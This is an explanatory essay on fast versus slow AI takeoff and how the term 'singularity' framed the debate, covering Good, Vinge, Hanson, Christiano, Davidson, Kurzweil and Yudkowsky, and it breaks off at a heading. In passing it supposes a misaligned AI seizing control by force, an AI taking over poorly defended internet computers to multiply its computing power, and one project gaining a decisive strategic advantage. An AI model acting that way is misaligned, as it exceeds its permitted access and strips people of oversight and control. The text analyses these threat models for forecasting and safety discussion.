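# Fast and slow AI takeoff, and how the idea of a singularity framed the debate

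## What takeoff and singularity mean

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), *takeoff* means either the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or the period in which its effects on the world accelerate sharply. The two periods need not coincide. Some people expect a takeoff to last days, some expect it to last decades, and others expect none. The length of a takeoff would affect how much warning the world had, and how long researchers could study weaker systems before having to deal with stronger ones.

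*Singularity* is an older word for much the same prospect. It has three senses: a quantity that becomes infinite at a finite date, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and a profound change in history. A change could be profound without being infinite or unforeseeable, so an argument for a singularity in one sense is not an argument for the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) gave up the word in *Superintelligence* because of its "disparate senses" and techno-utopian connotations, and wrote about an "intelligence explosion" instead.

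### The basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses a fairly strict definition in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He requires that AI can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. These include everything a person could do remotely and everything the brain does on site, so a plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at the problem, choosing a plan and deciding on each movement. A collection of narrow systems that together covered all the tasks would also qualify.

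*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best people at such work. Definitions differ on how far, and this affects estimates of takeoff speed. Davidson means AI that very significantly surpasses humans at nearly every cognitive task. Bostrom sets a higher end point, a machine whose intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. Definitions of AGI, the starting point, also differ. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean something milder by it than others do. If takeoff is measured from a milder AGI, the same course of events gives a longer takeoff.

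*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI helps make better AI, which then helps more. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case, in which each machine designs a better successor, and called it an *intelligence explosion*.

Self-improvement comes in degrees, and weak forms are common. *Superintelligence 6* (2014), an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter about speed, gives a hypothetical example in which Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use and its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvements arrive about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is real but far too weak to notice. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point after which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement.

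### Three questions inside "fast or slow"

"Fast" and "slow" can describe how long the transition takes. By rough convention, a fast takeoff lasts months or less and a slow one lasts years or longer, but the cutoffs vary widely between authors.

People also ask whether the transition departs from earlier trends. A *discontinuity*, or jump, is progress far above what the earlier trend predicted. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) adopts the researcher Katja Grace's measure of a jump's size, which is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate. If a technology had gained one point a year and a new machine added ten points at once, the jump would be ten years.

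Progress can be fast without being surprising. The textbook chapter *Takeoff*, from France's Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, contrasts computer processors, which improved enormously along a fairly steady trend, with nuclear weapons, which brought a sudden leap in explosive power. How surprising a change seems depends on which past trend is used to predict it. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, as Barnett points out, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the years 1700 to 1800 would have missed the industrial revolution. A longer series or a different curve might have made it less surprising.

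Takeoff scenarios also differ in whether a single project leaves everyone else behind or the whole world takes off more or less together. The economist Robin Hanson is the standard example of someone who expects the latter. Writers often call his view "slow", even though, by Barnett's account, he thinks AI could make the world economy double on a timescale of months. He disagrees with the idea that one project would outgrow the rest.

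The opposite combination is also possible. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on Issa Rice's wiki, records that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects no discontinuity in AI development but still thinks one project could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all others. If all projects are advancing quickly along the same curve, being a few months ahead may be enough to give one of them that advantage.

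### Four yardsticks

Writers who try to define takeoff precisely have proposed different things to measure. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) separates how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact grows, and shows that either could be faster. Regulation might keep very capable AI out of the economy for decades. Or regulation might keep AI's impact near zero until a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with people's, seized control by force. The impact would then be more sudden than the technical progress behind it.

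Bostrom measures how much calendar time a rise in AI capability takes. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI do what people intend), measures impact. His 2018 test is whether gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson also measures capability but starts earlier than Bostrom, at AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. Cotra looks at physical technology. She supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last 20 years or so, would then fit into one calendar year.

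| Author | What the yardstick measures | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Minutes to days | Decades or centuries ("moderate" is months or years) |
| Christiano, 2018 | Order of doublings in world output | No four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling | A complete four-year doubling comes first |
| Davidson, 2023 | Time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100% | No fixed cutoff; a month would be fast | No fixed cutoff; 50 years would be slow |
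| Cotra, 2026 | Years of physical-technology progress per calendar year | Centuries of progress in months, weeks or days | A science-fiction world within years |

A single forecast can fit different labels in this table. In 2023, Davidson's best guess was that going from 20% to full automation would take about three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He also guessed that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year. That last step is probably "moderate" on Bostrom's scale. Many readers would call the whole sequence fast, but it might well count as slow by Christiano's test.

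Davidson chose his starting point because he thinks people disagree most about the period before AGI, when AI is below human level but already very useful. He concedes that 20% is fairly arbitrary. 5% might reflect one lucky success, such as self-driving cars, and by 50% the transformation could be well under way. He estimates that at 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion.

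Statisticians already measure world output, but it can be a poor guide to what AI is able to do. In Davidson's growth model, even an unlimited supply of intellectual labour multiplies output only about fourfold until physical capital or technology also improves. Output can also mislead about timing. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI's part of the economy could grow for years while it was too small to move the total, and then quickly overtake everything else. Output figures would then show an abrupt change even though the technology had advanced slowly.

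Cotra's measure avoids some of this because it concerns what people or machines can build rather than what they sell. But there is no agreed index of progress across batteries, robots and spacecraft, so any number on her scale is a judgement.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Arguments about takeoff often depend on the shape of the growth curve. A quantity growing *exponentially* doubles in a fixed length of time. In *hyperbolic* growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink so quickly that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

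An economy of size 100 that doubles in 24 years grows about 3% a year, close to the world's present rate. If growth is exponential, every later doubling also takes 24 years. In the hyperbolic case below, each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 24 years, then 12, then 6, then 3.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 24 | 200 | 200 |
| 36 | 283 | 400 |
| 42 | 336 | 800 |
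| 45 | 367 | 1,600 |
| 48 | 400 | infinite |

For the first 24 years, an observer with rough data might not be able to tell which curve the economy was on. The shrinking intervals never add up to more than 48 years, however many there are, and this is the source of the mathematical sense of "singularity". A real economy would have to leave the curve before year 48.

World history gives some support to both hyperbolic and exponential growth. In David Roodman's estimates, which Davidson uses, the doubling of world output that ended in 1500 took 539 years, the one that ended in 1820 took 223, and the one that ended in 1913 took 33. This pattern looks roughly hyperbolic. Since 1913, doublings have taken between 15 and 31 years with no clear tendency to shorten, which is closer to exponential growth.

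### Why "slow takeoff" misleads

Suppose world output doubles over four years and then doubles again in one. Growth is about 19% a year for four years and 100% in the fifth, so output quadruples in five years. The shortest doubling in Davidson's table took 15 years and ended in 1977, with growth averaging a little under 5% a year. The growth in this scenario would be far faster than any on record, but it would still be a *slow* takeoff by Christiano's definition, because the four-year doubling came before the one-year doubling.

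Davidson restates Christiano's idea as a ratio between successive doubling times and counts a ratio of four or more as fast. Going straight from a four-year doubling to a one-year doubling is a borderline case, because the ratio is exactly four. Successive doublings in eight, four, two and one years would be slow under either definition, but would still multiply world output by 16 in 15 years.

Raemon (2024), in the LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, argued that newcomers, including policymakers, will hear "slow takeoff" and conclude that powerful AI is a long way off. Raemon thought it somewhat more likely that a smooth takeoff would bring powerful AI sooner. Early AI systems would already help to build later ones, so the process may finish earlier than if AI contributed little until the end. The post proposed the terms "smooth"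 and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard".

Astral Codex Ten's blog review *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* says that Davidson also dislikes the word. It compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but dangerously steep to ski down. "Smooth" is also inadequate because it describes the trend but not the duration, and a takeoff could stay on trend throughout and be over in a year.

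Christiano himself had made the related point that a slower takeoff gives AI "a larger impact on the world, sooner". He was comparing fast and slow takeoffs that reach superintelligence on about the same date. The slow takeoff makes the world stranger before then, because weaker AI is already transforming the economy years earlier, whereas in the fast takeoff AI has little effect until just before that date.

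Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a sudden takeoff, rejected this picture in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He objected that the date at which superintelligence comes within reach is not fixed, because it depends on what one believes about how intelligence improves. On his own graph, the slow curve begins to climb only shortly before the fast one peaks, and it reaches the top later.

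Whether a slow takeoff comes sooner depends largely on what each writer holds constant. If superintelligence arrives on the same date in both worlds, Christiano is right that a slow takeoff has larger effects earlier. Davidson's report instead holds constant the difficulty of training AGI, and a slower takeoff can still bring AGI sooner because useful early systems speed up the research. But someone who expects a sudden takeoff may also believe that superintelligence is easier to reach than others suppose, in which case the fast takeoff can come first.

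Yudkowsky also thought the doubling test was of little use. He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI killed everyone, so there would be no surge in output to measure.

### The four positions

The debate has four main positions, and each combines answers to the questions of duration, trend and scope.

Yudkowsky popularized the view that takeoff would be a sudden jump by one AI system, in which a single project crosses some threshold of ability and outstrips the rest of the world before anyone can respond.

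Those who expect *acceleration across the whole economy* (Christiano and Hanson are the usual examples) think that many AI systems, controlled by many different groups, will raise economic growth to unprecedented rates, and that no single project will get far ahead of the others.

The third position, *a rapid feedback loop in AI research*, is that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, better algorithms alone will be enough to make it superintelligent, perhaps within months, before factories, laboratories and the rest of the physical world have changed much.

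The *no takeoff* view is that AI will raise growth modestly or merely keep it from falling. Barnett notes that this could be true even if machines become superintelligent.

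## How the word singularity shaped the argument

The people who hold these four positions argue with metaphors. Most of these entered the debate between 1950 and 1998, from nuclear physics, mathematics, astronomy and flight. They imply things about speed, timing and place that the arguments do not always support.

### Piles and explosions

The nuclear image came first, in Alan Turing's (1950) paper on whether machines can think. Turing, a mathematician, compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea put to them. He thought a few were "supercritical", able to turn a single idea into a whole theory. He asked whether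 anyone could make a supercritical machine.

The threshold in this picture is an average of one new idea per idea. If each idea leads to 0.9 others, an idea from outside starts a chain that averages ten ideas, including the first, before it dies out. If each leads to 1.1 others, the fiftieth generation has about 117 ideas, and the numbers keep rising until something runs out. So a small improvement in a mind could greatly increase what it produces. Turing admitted that he had no evidence that thinking works this way, and he described the comparison as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

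The word "singularity" came from outside the debate about AI. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam did not make clear which of them had chosen the word, and he did not mention intelligent machines. A 1955 essay by von Neumann is as much about politics as machinery. He thought new technology was in conflict with the existing geographical and political units.

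In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. If Ulam and von Neumann had this meaning in mind, the original metaphor described a breakdown in regular behaviour and had little to do with infinite growth.

I. J. Good, who had worked under Turing as a wartime codebreaker, applied the idea of an explosion to machines. According to the book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested in 1951 that a machine would probably pass human intellect once it could do its own programming. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", putting the word in quotation marks. In 1962 he guessed that this was likely to happen by 1978 and would cost $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. His 1965 paper contains the full phrase "intelligence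 explosion". Good's explosion involves a succession of designers, each better than the last, rather than ideas multiplying inside one mind as in Turing's pile.

### Vinge and the failure of prediction

The mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he dates his first attempt in print to a January 1983 piece for *Omni* magazine. The idea grew out of his attempt to extrapolate technology for a story, when he found that he could not describe a world run by beings more intelligent than himself.

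Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because it was "a point where our models must be discarded". The essay also uses the images of an opaque wall across the future, an exponential runaway, a shock wave and an avalanche. Vinge imagined that the researchers responsible would be caught unawares while "just tweaking some parameters", and that the human era would end a month or two later, or a day or two later.

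Vinge did describe a sudden accident in one laboratory, but he also described computer networks "waking up" along with their users, and people becoming superhuman through closer and closer links with computers. He thought the last of these was very likely easier than pure AI, and it was already under way in many places, largely unnoticed.

Vernor Vinge argued for speed by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. People can try things out in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster, and machines would run such simulations faster still. This is a reason to expect progress to speed up a great deal, but it doesn't establish whether the change would take hours or decades.

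To clarify the concept, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), and 13 did. In his replies, Vinge told several of them that he had never meant that anything would become infinite, and he agreed that this implication was probably the name's greatest weakness. He had intended a comparison with general relativity, where a singularity is a place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated one has to replace it. He reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few years of further progress and that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than any in the past.

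The second claim is much weaker than saying that an opaque wall blocks our view of the future. Hanson had complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block to thinking seriously about what came next. Vinge kept his intuition that superhumans would be beyond us, but he conceded that he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

Hal Finney (1998), another participant, took up the common comparison between people facing superhumans and insects facing people. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, but its instinct to avoid large animals models people well enough to keep it out of some nets. We might similarly be able to predict a few simple things about much greater minds.

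On 7 September, Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and wanted to move on to timing. Nine days later he gave up, having concluded that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He thought Vinge's dramatic opinions about how fast the changes would come were not part of the concept.

### Hard and soft takeoff

The earliest known uses of "hard take-off" and "soft take-off" are in Vinge's replies to these critics. The replies were due by 1 September 1998, according to Hanson's announcement of the discussion, and people were debating them by 7 September. Vinge explained "soft takeoff" only in passing, as a slow transition, and did not define "hard take-off", so the terms may already have been in use.

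He hoped for a soft takeoff, which he considered far safer. A hard takeoff during an arms race was one of the few developments he thought might be really deadly, because two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win outright, would take enormous risks in the final hours. In a message headed *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) then sorted the future into three cases: no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard (extremely fast) takeoff that started in "fine-grained" distributed systems rather than a single machine. The next most likely was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage complex software.

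The vocabulary spread quickly among the same people. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that enhancing human brains had "a relatively long takeoff time". In April 2002, he answered a message that mentioned soft and hard takeoffs as models people had been discussing at the Extro5 conference.

Vinge later attached numbers to the terms in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. He defined a soft takeoff as one that takes years, perhaps with a beginning and end that people could dispute. A hard takeoff might be over in less than 100 hours and would have no obvious precursors. A three-month transition, which many people would now call fast, fits neither definition.

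"Foom", the slang for a hard takeoff, imitates the sound of something suddenly expanding. In the debate collected by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, Hanson used the word in the post titles "AI Go Foom" and "Emulations Go Foom", though he was sceptical about a single runaway system.

### How infinity came back

Vinge had rejected the word's association with infinity, but others were restoring it. In a letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000, Yudkowsky traced the word's meaning from mathematical functions that go to infinity, to the centre of a black hole, to a failure of prediction, and then back to infinity.

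Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the idea that progress could become infinite in a finite time. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and then computers take over the research. If they work twice as fast after each doubling, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In *Whose fault are the infinities?* (1999), Yudkowsky asked a mailing list whether his 1996 essay had been the first to suggest this.

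By 2000 he thought people were confusing this argument with any graph that shot upwards. His example was world population growth, which had nothing to do with machines improving themselves. Population had fitted a hyperbola better than an exponential, and on that curve it would become infinite in 2029.

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, made a graph central to the argument. *Machines of Loving Grace* explains that Kurzweil believes in a "law of accelerating returns", in which people use their tools to make better tools, so technology improves exponentially. It took five thousand years to get from the horse-drawn cart to the car, and less than a century to get from the car to the Moon. He expects about 20,000 years of progress this century, and by 2045 he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

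Kurzweil chose 2045 because it is the year his curve passes a level he considers important. The curve is exponential, so nothing unusual happens to it that year, and he does not expect infinite progress.

In "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007), Yudkowsky distinguished three ideas that people called the singularity. One school expects accelerating change along smooth curves, another expects a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and the third expects Good's intelligence explosion. The modest versions of these views are compatible, but the bold versions conflict, because someone who claims to predict the year of each invention from a curve cannot also claim that the future is unknowable.

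### Four images compared

| Image | Speed | A datable moment? | A single origin? | Can anyone predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical asymptote | Unlimited | Yes, the date at which the curve becomes infinite | No, the curve usually tracks a total | Exactly, up to the date |
| Event horizon | None in particular | Yes, though a traveller might not notice it | No | Not beyond the boundary |
| Explosion or chain reaction | Very fast after a threshold | Yes, the crossing of the threshold | Yes, one pile or bomb | The threshold, but not the details |
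| Aircraft taking off | A build-up and then a climb | Yes, when the wheels leave the ground | Yes, one aircraft | Yes, there is a pilot and a destination |

All four images suggest a datable moment, which is probably their least supported implication. Weak self-improvement is already common, so a strong feedback loop could develop gradually from weak ones. If a curve reaches infinity in 2029, the asymptote marks the latest year by which the trend must break, even though it looks like an exact date.

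Good's reasoning doesn't require there to be only one machine, or only one company that has it, so the idea of a single origin needs a separate argument. The images of the explosion and the aircraft make it easy to assume a single origin, while the other two images leave the question open.

Comparing AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction implies less about speed than it seems to. Whether a chain reaction grows depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to, but how fast it grows also depends on the time between generations. A nuclear power station, for example, runs a chain reaction at a steady rate for months. So even if machines can design better machines indefinitely, how fast they improve would also depend on how long each new design takes.

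A black hole's event horizon is the boundary from inside which no light escapes. The singularity is at the centre, where the equations break down. Vinge used the singularity for his comparison, but people usually take from him the idea of a limit to what we can see, which describes the event horizon. His arguments support a partial limit better than a total one. They are good reasons to distrust detailed forecasts about beings cleverer than ourselves, but Finney's butterfly suggests that cruder predictions might still be reliable.

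The aircraft is the mildest of the four metaphors. It gathers speed along a runway in full view and eventually levels off. The word "hard" contradicts much of what "takeoff" suggests, because a hard takeoff in Vinge's sense has no gradual, visible buildup. He compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake.

### Fast growth and singular growth

The computer scientist Ed Felten objected to the word "singularity" on mathematical grounds in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP. Computing power had doubled about every 18 months for some fifty years, a roughly ten-billion-fold increase. This growth was remarkable but still exponential, whereas a literal singularity would need doubling times that shrink to zero. Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect this of machine intelligence.

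He added that even shrinking doubling times are not always enough. If the nth doubling takes 12/n years, the doublings take 12 years, 6 years, 4 years, 3 years and so on. They become as short as you like, but their total length grows without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity. The times have to shrink faster than this, as they do when each is half the one before.

Felten also wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human life grows faster than exponentially over time. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that human history had done so. Population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%, and most measures of human output had accelerated similarly over the long run. Christiano agreed that growth rates could not keep rising forever. He thought the interesting question was whether they had room to reach 10% or 100% a year, because most people would count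 that as a singularity. This answers Felten's historical claim, but it uses "singularity" to mean a profound change rather than literally infinite growth.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly instead objects that every point on an exponential curve looks like the bend. If a quantity doubles every two years, its graph looks nearly flat in the past and nearly vertical in the future. Ten years later the quantity is 32 times as large, but once you redraw the axes to fit, the graph is identical and the bend is again just ahead. People at any date could therefore conclude that the singularity was about to happen.

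The objection works against exponential curves but not hyperbolic ones. In the table comparing an exponential economy with a hyperbolic one, the hyperbolic economy doubled in 24 years, then 12, then 6, then 3, and became infinite in year 48. At the end of each doubling, the time left before infinity equals the length of that doubling, so someone with clean data could work out where on the curve they were.

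Another of Kelly's readers compared the singularity to a phase transition, such as water freezing, in which the temperature falls smoothly while the structure of the material changes abruptly. The reader thought the singularity had always been about new forms of coordination appearing in this way, rather than about rates. Kelly agreed and admitted that he had confused the "old fashioned" singularity, which was a phase transition, with the intelligence explosion that was supposed to bring it about. He said that a phase transition could come "any day now". Kelly's objection still counts against anyone who reads a date off a smooth exponential, but it has little force against the claim that machines might cross some threshold of ability.

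### Does the word favour a fast takeoff?

Critics have suspected for years that the word "singularity" shaped the argument. Dvorsky and Naam debated the question in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* for the website io9. Ramez Naam, a novelist and futurist, said that a singularity means dividing by zero, and that being twice as intelligent as a person would not enable a machine to make itself infinitely intelligent. He thought the word encouraged "magical reasoning", in which the Singularity would take care of illness, poverty and the climate.

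George Dvorsky answered that nobody was claiming infinity, only that machine intelligence would go from zero to something very high "in fairly short order". His reply lends some support to the critics, because removing infinity left him with a claim about speed.

Other writers used "singularity" for slower changes. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, applied it to a change in the growth rate of the whole economy, which he thought historical trends might bring in about another century and a half. Kurzweil expects people and machines to merge over decades, and Vinge listed him among the writers who imagine a soft takeoff. The word alone therefore does not imply a particular speed. Vinge expected a very fast transition because of how quickly machines could run simulations.

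I would give more weight to two other effects. The texts suggest that the word encouraged people to look for a single moment and made them readier to stop thinking about what would happen after it.

Hanson and Naam both complain about these habits. The evidence comes from reading what people wrote. It includes no experiments in which readers saw the same forecast under different names, so any effect of the word on people's expectations remains an inference.

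### From "singularity" to "RSI"

"The Singularity", a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, is the best-known academic treatment of the subject. Chalmers used the word mainly for Good's intelligence explosion. He distinguished this from an explosion in speed alone, since machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent in any other way.

According to *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute in July 2000. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, partly because it had sold its old name to Singularity University, a separate organisation. The change is therefore only weak evidence that researchers had turned against the word "singularity". Bostrom's decision to avoid the word in 2014 is better evidence, because he objected to its meanings and associations. Dvorsky, too, ended his debate with Naam by saying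 that it was time to retire the term, which "describes what we don't know rather than what we do know".

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, revived the word "singularity" in June 2025 with an essay called "The Gentle Singularity". He opened by saying that humanity was past the event horizon and the takeoff had started, then described a change that people would experience as gradual. The event horizon fits this description fairly well, since a traveller can cross one without noticing, but the asymptote does not fit it at all.

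By late 2026, many people who followed AI research closely were talking about "RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. Unlike "singularity", the term names a mechanism and implies nothing about infinity or the limits of prediction. People still argue about whether takeoff will happen at a distinct moment, and the policy writer Dean Ball wrote a post about the terminology and how to approach it.

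Mowshowitz (2026) discusses Ball's post, among other reactions to recent progress, in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He accepts that RSI is "not technically one singular moment" but finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun. By then, people are increasingly out of the loop, progress is accelerating, and there is reason to expect the acceleration to continue through what would once have been many years of progress.

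He also separates several events that people treat as one when they ask how much time is left. AI might take over AI research well before it has much effect on the physical world, and people might lose the ability to change course before any takeover is visible. All the events on his list except the death of everyone lack a clear boundary.

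## The case for a sudden jump by one AI system

The case for a sudden jump builds on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts from the paragraph in which Good set it out in 1965. Good's reasoning has four steps:

1. People can build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
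2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine could design a better machine than people could.
4. The better machine could do the same, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind.

The last step works only if each improvement makes the next at least as easy to find, a premise Good did not state. Chalmers called a version of this premise the "proportionality thesis," which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

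Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself. If every later machine also manages 10%, the tenth successor is 2.6 times as capable as the first machine and the hundredth is nearly 14,000 times as capable. But if each gain is half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), capability levels off about 21% above that of the first machine. Every machine in that series still designs a better one, so the first three steps can be true without an explosion.

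Good's premises don't establish how fast a takeoff would be or how many machines would be involved, so the case for a sudden jump by one system needs further premises about both.

Good assumed more than he needed to in one respect. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection produced human minds without being able to do any computer science, so an AI that was worse than human engineers but tried far more designs might also start the process. He guesses that starting it would take much less than many sped-up copies of von Neumann.

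### Reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky worked out his version of the argument in blog posts during his 2008 debate with Hanson. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains the main idea with a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. An owner who spends the interest still gets $500 a year a century later, while one who uses it to buy more bonds at the same rate has about $1.3 million by then.

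People already use their discoveries to improve their tools and institutions, but nobody has been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to enlarge the human brain, speed up its neurons or redesign the way it thinks. An AI could do the equivalent of all three to itself, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history.

*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that a system that feeds its output back into itself should either stop improving or improve explosively ("FOOM"). A gentle takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which Yudkowsky thinks unlikely.

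One reader of the post objected that compound growth can happen at any rate, so no special value separates fast from slow. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a takeoff of six months if, as he admitted, nobody could calculate the trajectory. He answered that the human timescale is a narrow range, and that an AI would probably be either too slow for us to notice or too fast for us to follow. The second reader replied that AI starts out tied to the human timescale, because people do the early research and make the parts. This seems right, so Yudkowsky's answer works only if AI can quickly stop depending on people for research and parts.

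Yudkowsky concedes that most self-improving systems stop improving. A compiler, which turns code into a form a computer can run, can optimize itself, for example, but this does not start a runaway process. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he explains that feedback achieves nothing if the system's output is flat or bounded.

### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Its multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) contrasts a k of 0.9994 with a k of 1.0006, a difference of about one layer of bricks in the pile. A chain reaction dies out after about 1,700 neutrons on average at the lower value, but keeps growing at the higher one until somebody stops it.

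The figure of 1.0006 is correct. Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952) gives "about 1.0006" for the pile with all its neutron-absorbing cadmium removed. Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, gives the same number but relies on Fermi's report. Yudkowsky's doubling time of two minutes is less certain, because Fermi reports a doubling about every minute with the cadmium fully out.

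The growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late. Yudkowsky calculates that k would have been 0.9946 without them, too low to sustain the reaction. He says that if the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, which is probably too short. Doubling at this k takes about 1,155 generations, and a generation in a graphite reactor lasts roughly a thousandth of a second, so the reaction would have doubled about once a second. That is still far too fast for someone moving a control rod by hand.

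He uses the same factor to separate three possible futures for AI:

- In a *fizzle*, k is below one. Each modest gain in ability takes exponentially more computing power, so millions of artificial von Neumanns achieve little more than one.
- In a *combustion*, k is slightly above one. AI gradually takes over more of the world's intellectual work and economic growth speeds up, which is roughly the view he attributes to Hanson.
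- In an *explosion*, k is well above one and each round is short, because the AI can rewrite its code or rent more computers without waiting for new chip factories.

The reactor shows that a small change can have enormous effects, but not that such a change comes without warning. Fermi's standard reading rose from 42 counts a minute when the pile had 15 layers to 4,400 at 51 layers and 12,400 at 54. His team plotted these readings and could predict that the pile would become critical at about the 56th layer. Yudkowsky answers that Fermi understood neutrons, while nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. Even if there were signs of a coming jump in AI, people might therefore miss them because they did not know what to measure.

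### From apes to people

Yudkowsky starts with human evolution to argue that intelligence can keep improving without becoming much harder to improve. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a similar general anatomy, yet no number of chimpanzees could do one person's intellectual work. If every step in intelligence were much harder than the last, the later steps should have taken evolution much longer. By his dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, but only about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from us.

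His second argument is based on the growth of the brain. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. When a mutation made thinking more efficient, the brain could have shrunk to save energy while doing the same amount of thinking. Instead, brains grew, which suggests that extra thinking was still worth the energy and that better "software" made extra "hardware" more valuable.

Yudkowsky concludes that if evolution could make such large gains by testing random mutations, engineers who can plan ahead should do at least as well. He sees no reason for further gains to become much harder just above the human level.

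This is the most substantial evidence for the jump, but it comes from a single case, and Yudkowsky acknowledges several problems with it. Natural selection may have acted more strongly on brains in later years, as competition between early humans came to depend on wits. Language also lets people build on what earlier generations learned, so the Moon landing reflects civilization as well as individual brains. In *Hard Takeoff* he says only that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a threshold in general intelligence.

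### Unused hardware

A *hardware overhang* exists when the world has much more computing power than current AI methods can use well. A better algorithm could then use the surplus immediately.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it plans. It takes over poorly defended computers across the internet and gets 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement to its code has a bigger effect because the code runs on more machines. The extra hardware could push the AI's multiplication factor from below one to above one. He notes that our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas an AI might expand five-thousandfold in five minutes.

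The argument is weaker now than in 2008 for AI systems that need a lot of computing power. AI companies train their best systems on the largest clusters of computers they can build, so a system that already needs such a cluster could not easily get thousands of times more computing power. But if somebody discovered an algorithm that needed very little, it would have a much larger surplus to use than in 2008.

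### Why one system might leave the others behind

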